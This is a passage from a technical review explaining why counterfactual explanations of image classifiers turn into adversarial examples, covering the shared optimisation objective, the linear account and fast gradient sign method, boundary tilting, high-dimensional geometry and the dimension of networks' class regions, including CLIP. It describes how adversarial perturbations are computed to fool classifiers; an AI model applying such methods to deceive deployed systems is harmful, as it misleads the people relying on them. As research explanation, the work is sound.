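# Why counterfactual explanations of image classifiers turn into adversarial examples

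## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and the search both use

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes what would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea from philosophy into machine learning. In their first example, a lender's software turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, but would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The explanation tells the applicant that the decision depended on income and that another £15,000 a year would have been enough. The applicant doesn't need to know how the software works to understand this.

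The same method tends to go wrong on photographs. Suppose a program labels a photograph "building", and an engineer wants to know what would have made the label "car". A search for the nearest picture labeled "car" usually returns a picture of the same building that looks identical to the original. The difference, a faint speckle, shows up only when one picture is subtracted from the other pixel by pixel. Security researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. They call the change the perturbation. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it can resemble random noise. The study shows two visual counterfactuals (counterfactual explanations in the form of images) for a classifier that sorts faces into smiling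 and not smiling, one labeled "true" and the other "false".

### Images, scores and distances

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has a red, green and blue value at every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. This list is a vector, which we can picture as a point, x, in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Each number usually runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), in steps of 1/255. A loan application is also a vector, but a much shorter one.

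The classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class from x. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so a class whose score is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the probability. The class with the highest score is the classifier's decision. The decision changes across the decision boundary, which is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score.

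A search for a nearby point across that boundary uses the gradient to choose which way to move. For a given image, the gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises or falls as each of the 150,528 numbers increases. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, while the images stay fixed. A counterfactual search adjusts the image instead of the weights.

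"Nearby" also needs a definition. A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and this field often uses three. The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change.

The l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms can rank the same changes very differently. A perturbation that moves every number in the image by 8/255, some up and some down, has an l-infinity norm of 0.031, an l2 norm of about 12 and an l1 norm of about 4,700. Each number moves by about 3 per cent of the full range, which is hard to notice and is a common upper limit in robustness research. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives norms of 1, 1.7 and 3. The perturbation of the whole image is therefore about thirty times smaller than the single-pixel change by l-infinity, but more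 than a thousand times larger by l1.

### One objective, two literatures

Wachter and colleagues turn the request for an explanation into a minimisation problem. Write f for the classifier's output, y′ for the output the applicant would have liked, and x′ for the alternative input. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · (f(x′) − y′)²

The first term is the distance from the original input. The second is a penalty for missing the target output, and λ sets its weight. When λ is near zero, the best solution is to leave x unchanged, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. A single run can end in a poor local solution, so they start from several random points and keep the best result. They also point out that the different solutions can serve as several explanations of one decision, which is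 useful if the nearest one depends on something the applicant cannot change.

Four years earlier Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had written down almost the same problem. They wanted the smallest perturbation r that gives the image x + r a chosen label l. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

with every number in x + r held between 0 and 1. The loss is the error measure from the network's own training: it is small when the network assigns label l with confidence. Now replace x + r with x′ and l with y′, and divide the whole expression by c, which changes its value but leaves its minimum in the same place. The result is

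‖x′ − x‖ + (1/c) · loss(x′, y′)

This is Wachter's objective with 1/c in the role of λ.

| Part of the search | Counterfactual explanation | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close | d(x, x′), by default a weighted l1 norm | the l2 norm of r = x′ − x |
| Reaching the target | squared gap between output and target | training loss for the target label |
| Balance between the two | λ on the output term | c on the distance term, so 1/c matches λ |
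| Permitted values | restrictions added case by case | every pixel value between 0 and 1 |
| Optimiser | Adam | L-BFGS |

The optimiser, in the last row, matters least. Both optimisers follow gradients, and Wachter and colleagues report that any method capable of training the classifier seems to do equally well. The two penalties differ in shape, but both push the output towards the target. Researchers have argued at length only about the distance. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, leave out even these differences and write both searches as a single constrained problem: minimise d(x, x′) subject to the classifier giving x′ the label y′. Wachter and colleagues had already noticed the overlap, and wrote that one standard attack is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

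Researchers in the two literatures used the search for different purposes. Wachter and colleagues, writing about European data protection law, hoped to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. Szegedy and colleagues were testing the assumption that a change to a picture too small to alter what it depicts should not change a neural network's label. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates the difference with a postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 for each letter that goes astray. Its engineers would use counterfactuals to check which strokes the machine relies on, while a dishonest sender would use adversarial examples to collect the €5.

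Freiesleben also points out that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, which presupposes a correct label, and neither objective contains a term for one. He imagines a perfect classifier of digits. The search would still find the nearest input with a different label, perhaps a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, and that input would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example. So the shared objective does not by itself make the two identical. The location of the classifier's decision boundary determines whether the nearest input across it is a redrawn digit or the old digit with speckle on it.

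Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network, and the change was always speckle. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits them with the first attack on deep image classifiers, although Freiesleben traces attacks on simpler models back to 2004. Against AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich".

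Random noise is much less effective than the search at causing misclassification. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Perturbations found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

Some of these perturbations also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the digit collection, then tested perturbations made for a network from one half on a network from the other. At their original size, the perturbations raised the second network's error only to 5.9 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. Enlarged to 0.1, they raised it to 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for noise.

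### Where researchers put the fault

The same computation yields a sensible explanation of a loan decision but an apparently useless one of how a photograph was classified. Browne and Swift call this the "explanatory divide". Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) still warn in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that the search for a visual counterfactual can "inadvertently collapse into an adversarial attack".

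One proposed cause is how the search measures change. Wachter and colleagues blamed the distances that attack researchers favour, and also suspected that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the set of real images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, also hold that the choice of distance determines whether a perturbation is meaningful or adversarial. Browne and Swift reject both of Wachter's reasons and blame the use of pixels. They argue that no distance over pixels can fix the result, because the redness of a single pixel, unlike income, means nothing to the person reading the explanation.

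Other researchers blame the classifier. They argue that if an invisible change flips the label, the boundary is in the wrong place and should be moved by adversarial training. During this training, an attacker's search repeatedly produces perturbed images that raise the network's error, and the network trains on those images with their correct labels. If this works, the classifier becomes robust, meaning that its output resists small perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits and got a small network's test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a similar network without it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that the method was impractical at the time because it required a search that took a lot of computation inside the training loop.

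Another group leaves the classifier unchanged and restricts the search to realistic images. The central concept is the data manifold, the low-dimensional set of inputs that look like real data within the space of all possible inputs. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a simple example, images of a heart shape that are 64 pixels by 64. Each image is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but if the heart can only move sideways, move up and down, rotate and change size, four numbers are enough to specify it. The images therefore form a four-dimensional surface. A search is on-manifold as long as it stays on this surface. A step in a direction that corresponds to none of the four changes takes it off-manifold, to an image that is no longer a clean picture of a heart.

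Nobody knows the corresponding number for photographs. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those figures are probably too low. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later work found this kind of method severely underestimates the dimension. It cites 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for the whole digit collection. Even if the estimates for photographs were ten times too low, the manifold would still have far fewer than 150,528 dimensions.

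Images may not lie on a single surface either. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that several separate manifolds of different dimension, roughly one for each class, describe common image collections better than one does. A handwritten 2 can deform smoothly into any other 2, but on the way to an 8 it would probably pass through shapes that are neither. This is a problem for a counterfactual search, which has to move an image from one class to another.

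No one has an explicit formula for the manifold, so these researchers use a generator instead, which is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The space of possible codes is its latent space. Changing the code instead of the pixels confines the search to images that the generator can produce, and Zaher and colleagues treat the set of these images as the data manifold.

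A diffusion model is a generator that uses a network trained to predict the random noise mixed into real images in varying amounts. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. To make a counterfactual, it starts instead from a partly noised copy of the original photograph, and the classifier's gradient steers the steps towards the target class.

Finally, some researchers deny that anything has gone wrong. Ilyas and colleagues, whose position Freiesleben describes as radically different, showed in 2019 that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data that predict the label very well, although people don't use them. Researchers usually call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny perturbation can reverse them. If this is right, the speckle on the photograph of the building accurately shows what the classifier responds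 to. A method that keeps the speckle out would then make the explanation easier to read but less faithful to the classifier.

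## How many tiny pixel changes add up to a changed decision

Moving one number in a photograph by one brightness step does almost nothing to a classifier's score. But the photograph has 150,528 numbers, and if each one moves a step in whichever direction helps, the effects add up. The sum is easiest to work out for a linear score,

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the image, w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Let f be the car score minus the building score, so that the label changes from "building" to "car" where f rises through zero. A perturbation r then changes f by w·r, whatever the image was.

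### The cheapest change to a linear score

Suppose f has to rise by m. The product w·r equals ‖w‖₂ · ‖r‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and r, so a perturbation of a given length raises f most when it points the same way as w. The shortest perturbation that does the job is

r = m w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is m/‖w‖₂. It takes the image straight to the decision boundary, at a right angle. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard built an attack on this formula in *DeepFool* (2015). With several classes, the attack heads for whichever boundary is nearest. On a network, which is only roughly linear, it repeats the step until the label changes.

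If instead each number can change by at most e, f rises the most when every number moves by exactly e, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each number then adds e times the size of its weight, so f rises by e‖w‖₁.

Random noise of the same size also moves every number by e, but with random signs, so most of the contributions cancel. The total averages zero, with a standard deviation of e‖w‖₂. The aligned change therefore beats noise by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, their average size is σ√(2/π), which makes ‖w‖₁ about dσ√(2/π) for d numbers and ‖w‖₂ about σ√d. Dividing one by the other gives

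‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ ≈ √(2d/π)

For a photograph this is about 310. For a loan application with 10 features it is 2.5.

To see what that does to a decision, let ‖w‖₂ be 1 and e be 1/255, a single brightness step. The aligned change raises f by about 1.2, while noise typically moves it by 0.004 in one direction or the other. If only the two classes are in contention, a lead of 1.2 for "building" corresponds to a probability of 77 per cent. A change of one brightness step, which nobody could see, is enough to overturn any decision less confident than that. Eight steps, the common limit in robustness research, move f by 9.7 and overturn a decision at 99.99 per cent. (Pixels that are already fully dark or fully bright can move only one way, which lowers these figures somewhat.)

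With 10 features and the same ‖w‖₂, raising f by 1.2 means moving every feature by 48 per cent of its range, which any applicant would notice. Yet the shortest sufficient change, measured by the l2 norm, has length 1.2 in both the table and the photograph, because m/‖w‖₂ does not depend on d. That length comes to about 0.38 per feature in the table but only 0.003 per number in the photograph, which is less than one brightness step. So the boundary doesn't have to be unusually close in l2 distance for the change to be invisible.

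The same arithmetic explains why classifiers tolerate random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation to change a linear classifier's decision, or 388 times as long for the photograph. In a worked example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the shortest perturbation has length 0.1 in any number of dimensions, but the noise needed grows with the number of dimensions and is at least 15 times as long as the perturbation at 2,500. Szegedy and colleagues' handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so √d is 28, roughly in line with the 17-fold gap between their noise and their perturbations.

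### From a linear score to a network

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this linear account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are linear enough for many small effects to add up to a changed decision, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. The usual guess at the time was nearly the opposite, that the networks were too nonlinear and had pockets of misclassification scattered through the space of images. The paper also points out that an ordinary image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255. A classifier's output should therefore stay the same when every pixel changes by less than that, but a linear classifier's output will change if it has enough inputs.

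To test the idea, they used the gradient of the network's training loss in place of w. Their fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by e in the direction given by the gradient's sign. A single straight step should work badly on a strongly curved function. On handwritten digits, with e at 0.25, the method raised a deep network's error to 89.4 per cent, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. The error of a purely linear classifier rose to 99.9 per cent. Against GoogLeNet, a large classifier of photographs, a step equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store was enough to change the label of their example.

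Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the network's ten class scores. The plots were made of nearly straight segments, and the wrong label held over a wide range of step sizes. Any direction that partly agrees with the gradient will produce a wrong label if the step is long enough. This would explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, as Szegedy and colleagues had found, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. When the deep network and the linear classifier both got a perturbed digit wrong, they gave the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. For the deep network and a much less linear type of model, the figure was 54.3 per cent. These results support the account fairly well, although Goodfellow and colleagues concede that it leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

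### Wachter's search on a locally linear model

If a network is close to linear around a given image, Wachter's objective has an exact solution there. With squared l2 distance, the search minimises

‖r‖₂² + λ(w·r − m)²

Setting the gradient to zero gives r = λ(m − w·r)w, so r has to be a multiple of w. Solving for the multiple gives

r = m w / (‖w‖₂² + 1/λ)

This is the shortest perturbation, scaled down so that the score stops short of its target. When ‖w‖₂ is 1, the score moves 50 per cent of the way to the target with a λ of 1, 90 per cent with a λ of 9, and 99 per cent with a λ of 99. No finite λ moves it all the way, which is why Wachter and colleagues have to keep raising λ.

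Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive the same formula. They put the weight on the distance term instead, so their λ corresponds to 1/λ here and has to shrink towards zero. (Anyone using the 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues should ignore its finite "optimal" λ, which comes from a factor of 1/λ that went missing in the appendix. The published version corrects it.)

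They then compare this solution with two attacks. The first, DeepFool, takes a step of exactly m w/‖w‖₂² on a linear model, where m is the distance of the score from zero. The second, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, minimises ‖r‖₂² plus c times a loss. With two classes, the loss is twice the amount by which f falls short of zero, and it is zero once f reaches zero. When c is below m/‖w‖₂², the solution is r = cw, which stops before the boundary. At c = m/‖w‖₂² the solution reaches the boundary, and raising c further doesn't change it because the loss is already zero. So if Wachter's target is f = 0 and λ is very large, all three methods return the same image.

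For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between the explanation and the adversarial example. On a linear model the exact l2 distance between Wachter's solution and cw is

|m / (‖w‖₂² + 1/λ) − c| · ‖w‖₂

Their printed bound is much looser because it contains a matrix that also acts on directions at right angles to w, where neither method moves. This makes the bound grow without limit as λ rises, even though the two solutions can be made to meet there. They report that none of their tests violated the bounds, but that isn't strong evidence when the bounds are this loose.

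Their direct comparison is more convincing. They ran the methods on three tables of personal data, covering income, bail decisions and credit, with both logistic regression and small neural networks. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation between Wachter's method and the two attacks was between 0.88 and 0.98. None of the tests used images, so the similarity between explanations and attacks is not limited to images. A person can read the resulting changes in a table, such as a change in working hours, but in a photograph the same formula spreads the change over so many pixel values that no one can see it.

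### Why the search never reaches a real edit

A gradient search that starts at the original image begins at distance zero, where the squared distance has no slope, so its first step depends only on the score. On a linear model, every step of plain gradient descent then lies along w. Wachter and colleagues start from random points instead, but on a linear model this leads to the same result because the objective has only one minimum. Their optimiser, Adam, does not avoid the problem either. It rescales each pixel's step by the size of that pixel's recent gradients. On the first step this makes all the changes equal in size, which is the fast gradient sign method.

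The edit that a person would want to see incurs a far larger penalty. Suppose that repainting a tenth of the photograph would add a convincing car, typically changing each repainted number by 0.3. The l2 length of that edit is about 37, against 1.2 for the speckle. Since the objective squares the distance, the penalty is about 900 times as large. As λ rises from a low value, the benefit of changing the label outweighs the speckle's penalty long before it outweighs the car's, and the search stops as soon as the label changes.

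Under the l1 norm, the smallest change that raises f by a given amount alters only the pixel values with the largest weights. With Gaussian weights and ‖w‖₂ equal to 1, raising f by 1.2 takes more than a hundred pixel values, each moved across its full range. The result would be a scatter of coloured dots that still doesn't look like a car.

### Whether image size is to blame

Larger images therefore seem bound to be more vulnerable. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that the effect grows as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected it to grow in proportion to d, because they assumed that the average weight stays the same size. But engineers start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, so that a neuron with more inputs doesn't produce a larger output. The paper proves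 that, for a wide class of networks at that starting point, the gradient of each score has an l2 norm of about 1 at any image size, while its l1 norm grows as √d. The ‖w‖₂ of 1 in the worked example is therefore a reasonable scale, at least for an untrained network.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether training removes the effect. They enlarged small photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on size, but the l1 norm of the gradient still rose in line with √d, and the networks trained on larger images were easier to fool. Since copying pixels adds no information, the researchers attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers and not the images.

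Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already rejected the argument from dimension. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, w·r grows, but so does w·x, and their ratio stays the same. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. Its error was 2.7 per cent both times. To make it misclassify 99 per cent of the digits, they needed perturbations of l2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. That is a change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

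The two experiments are probably compatible. Suppose every pixel becomes k identical copies. A classifier can give each copy 1/k of the original weight, which changes neither its scores nor e‖w‖₁. A support vector machine tends to do this, because its training penalises a large ‖w‖₂ and splitting the weight equally minimises that norm. The networks' gradients shrank more slowly, as 1/√d, so the total effect grew. Adversarial training supports this reading. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made it strong enough, the dependence on image size disappeared, though accuracy had begun to suffer by then. Extra pixels can increase the total effect of small changes, but whether they do, and by how much, depends on the classifier's weights.

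Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples at all. Their images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. A support vector machine learns weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. The shortest way to its boundary turns the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also call that picture halfway between the classes. The score here is linear and the image has 10,000 pixels, yet the search returns a proper explanation. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples. (Tanay and Griffin don't go back to blaming nonlinearity, which they think unnecessary too.)

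They add that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers of digits are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas GoogLeNet's are invisible and look like noise. The linear account does not predict that difference. It gives the effect of a small change on the score once the weights are known, but the label flips only if e‖w‖₁ is large compared with the gap in score between real images of the two classes. In the black-and-white problem, that gap is as large as the weights allow because the classes differ at every pixel with a nonzero weight, but in a trained photograph classifier it must be much smaller.

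Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, confirmed that adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimension rises, across several image collections and many kinds of network. They leave open whether the main cause is how images are distributed in high-dimensional space or how the networks are designed. Tanay and Griffin argue that training can tilt the decision boundary until it lies close to the data, along directions in which real images hardly vary.

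## Why trained classifiers put a class boundary close to every image

Trained networks put class boundaries so close to photographs that a change too small to see can cross one. A classifier could in principle be accurate and keep its boundaries halfway between the classes, where only a visible change would reach them. This section covers geometric explanations, which concern where the boundary runs and how much of the space of images lies on each side of it.

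### Tilting the boundary where images hardly vary

Tanay and Griffin start from the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Take a linear classifier with two coordinates: u, which separates the two classes, and z, which is close to zero for every real image. Let its score be

f = u cos θ + z sin θ

When θ is zero, the score depends only on u, and the boundary is perpendicular to the u axis. As θ grows, the boundary tilts. Because z is so small, u still determines the sign of f for almost every real image, so the labels hardly change. But the distance from a real image to the boundary shrinks to about |u| cos θ, and the shortest path there comes to run mostly along z.

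For normally distributed data, the share of labels that change when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

(1/π) · [arctan(s tan θ₂) − arctan(s tan θ₁)]

where s is the spread of the data along z divided by its spread along u. In Tanay and Griffin's example s is 0.001, and the boundary tilts from 9 degrees to 81. Only 0.2 per cent of the labels change, while the distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was. Tilting on to 89.1 degrees would cut the distance to about a sixtieth and change 2 per cent of the labels. A test set would barely register the first tilt, and a search for the nearest counterfactual would follow it straight out of the data.

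Tanay and Griffin think that overfitting causes the tilt. They returned to their black-and-white images, a linear problem that had produced no adversarial examples, and replaced 5 per cent of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get the error below 2.5 per cent. With a suitable penalty on large weights, a support vector machine learned almost the same boundary as before. Without the penalty, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise, by tilting its boundary through 97 per cent of a right angle. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, even though this classifier was linear.

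A classifier trained on handwritten 3s and 7s behaved similarly. As the penalty weakened, the angle between its boundary and the one midway between the average 3 and the average 7 grew from about 4.5 degrees to about 83 degrees. The test error was lowest somewhere in between. In an extreme case, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training so that every direction had the same variance, which inflated directions that contained little more than rounding error. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5 per cent, and a perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to move an image across its boundary.

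It is only a hypothesis that the boundaries of deep networks tilt in a similar, nonlinear way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why perturbations computed on such networks stay closer to real images. Tilting convincingly explains how a classifier can be accurate and still have a boundary close to the images. Overfitting is less convincing as the only cause of tilting, because networks that never see the same training example twice can also have nearby boundaries.

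### Errors that are rare but never far away

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known as *Adversarial Spheres*), trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million freshly sampled points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers then searched for errors while staying on the inner sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. The errors they found were on average 0.18 from the random starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

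The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. To keep errors as far as possible from other points, one would gather them into a cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that holds even 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so it comes close to nearly everything. If the classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

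Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. An error rate of 1 per cent in 500 dimensions gives 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to this limit. On the spheres, then, the only way to push the errors away is to make far fewer of them.

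Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, treated as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. It holds for any classifier and for any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

a random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an l2 distance ε of an image with another label. U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the images spread evenly over the whole cube. With U at 1 and ε at 1, the probability is 99.97 per cent, and a change of that length is invisible in a photograph.

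But a class with U equal to 1 consists of television static. If each number in a class of photographs were random within only half of its range, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, which is equivalent to changing every number by about a third of its full range. Real photographs are far more concentrated. If they lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose thickening the manifold with a little noise before applying the theorem, but U would still be enormous.

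Shafahi and colleagues, like Tanay and Griffin, doubt that dimension is the cause, and they prove that enlarging images by copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. They also compared handwritten digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs made of 3,072 numbers each. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the photographs' greater complexity, and they call the question in their title ill-posed.

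Gilmer and colleagues tested how far a boundary can be from handwritten digits at a given error rate. A flat boundary across the direction in which digits vary most can put 1 per cent of them on the wrong side and still lie at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The average distance was only 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error of 0.7 per cent, and about 5 for an adversarially trained one with an error of 1.4 per cent. So the ordinary network's boundaries were much closer than they had to be. Gilmer and colleagues also placed a flat boundary across a direction in which digits hardly vary. Only 1 digit in 10,000 lay beyond it, yet its average distance from the digits was 0.084. This is Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, and for digits it explains the nearby errors better than the concentration theorem does.

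Human vision is a problem for any claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. The theorems apply to every rule that assigns labels to images, including whatever rule a person follows when labeling photographs. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites human performance as evidence against the hypothesis that no robust classifier exists. If people label photographs accurately and small perturbations don't change their answers, then the theorems' assumptions must not hold for photographs. But nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system to search for perturbations that would fool them. Perturbations made for networks don't fool people, but others of the same size might.

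Even the spheres have a robust solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs one, and Gilmer and colleagues found another with a network that squares its inputs. With unlimited training data, this network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on only a million points, it got the boundary wrong along most of the 500 axes, but the mistakes cancelled out so well that it made no errors on 20 million test points.

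*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of geometry to prove that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Training starts from random weights, so it would have to push the boundaries away from the images to remove these adversarial examples, and the ordinary training objective has no term for this.

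### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole region behind the boundary. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images x to which the network gives class c a probability above 90 per cent:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

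D is the number of values in an image. The set for "cat" includes most photographs of cats and anything else the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise, with each value between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the log probability of "cat", clip any value that leaves the permitted range, and repeat until the probability passes 90 per cent. This is a counterfactual search without the distance term. They run the search from up to a million starting images and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways.

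The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

The first estimate equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. The second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In a d-dimensional set, the second distance is typically 2^(1/d) times the first, or 1.035 times for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high values as lower bounds.

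The researchers first tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered test images correctly but none correctly under attack. Its regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class had about 10. On ImageNet, a standard network's regions filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, against about 20 for real photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so they call the mismatch between the network's categories and human ones exponential.

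Salvatore and colleagues found the same thing in CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP has no fixed classes. It scores how similar any image is to any text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6, and found them as easily for "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" as for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The sets of images for each description had indistinguishable dimensions, and samples from all of them looked like noise. Training on captions had evidently not prevented noise-like images from scoring high. Fort had already shown in 2021 that adversarial examples fool CLIP.

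| Model and images | Participation ratio: real images | Participation ratio: model's region | Neighbour estimate: real images | Neighbour estimate: model's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,060 | 20 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 20 | 150 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 20 | over 130,000 | not estimated | not estimated |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 20 | over 135,000 | 45 | at least 3,450 |

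The figures for the most robust networks come from Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. The classifiers came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. If large regions cause adversarial examples, classifiers with higher robust accuracy should have regions of lower dimension, and those regions should lie further from an image of random noise. Both predictions held. The squared distance from noise to the region was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Robust ImageNet classifiers followed the same pattern.

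### How a large region comes close to every image

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to connect dimension with distance. They replace the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid that has a random centre in the cube, and ask how far it is from a random point. Along any axis, the positions of the point and the centre each have a variance of 1/12, so the squared gap between them averages 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, the search has to close the whole gap. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre and the search only has to reach the surface. The expected squared distance is therefore about

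(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

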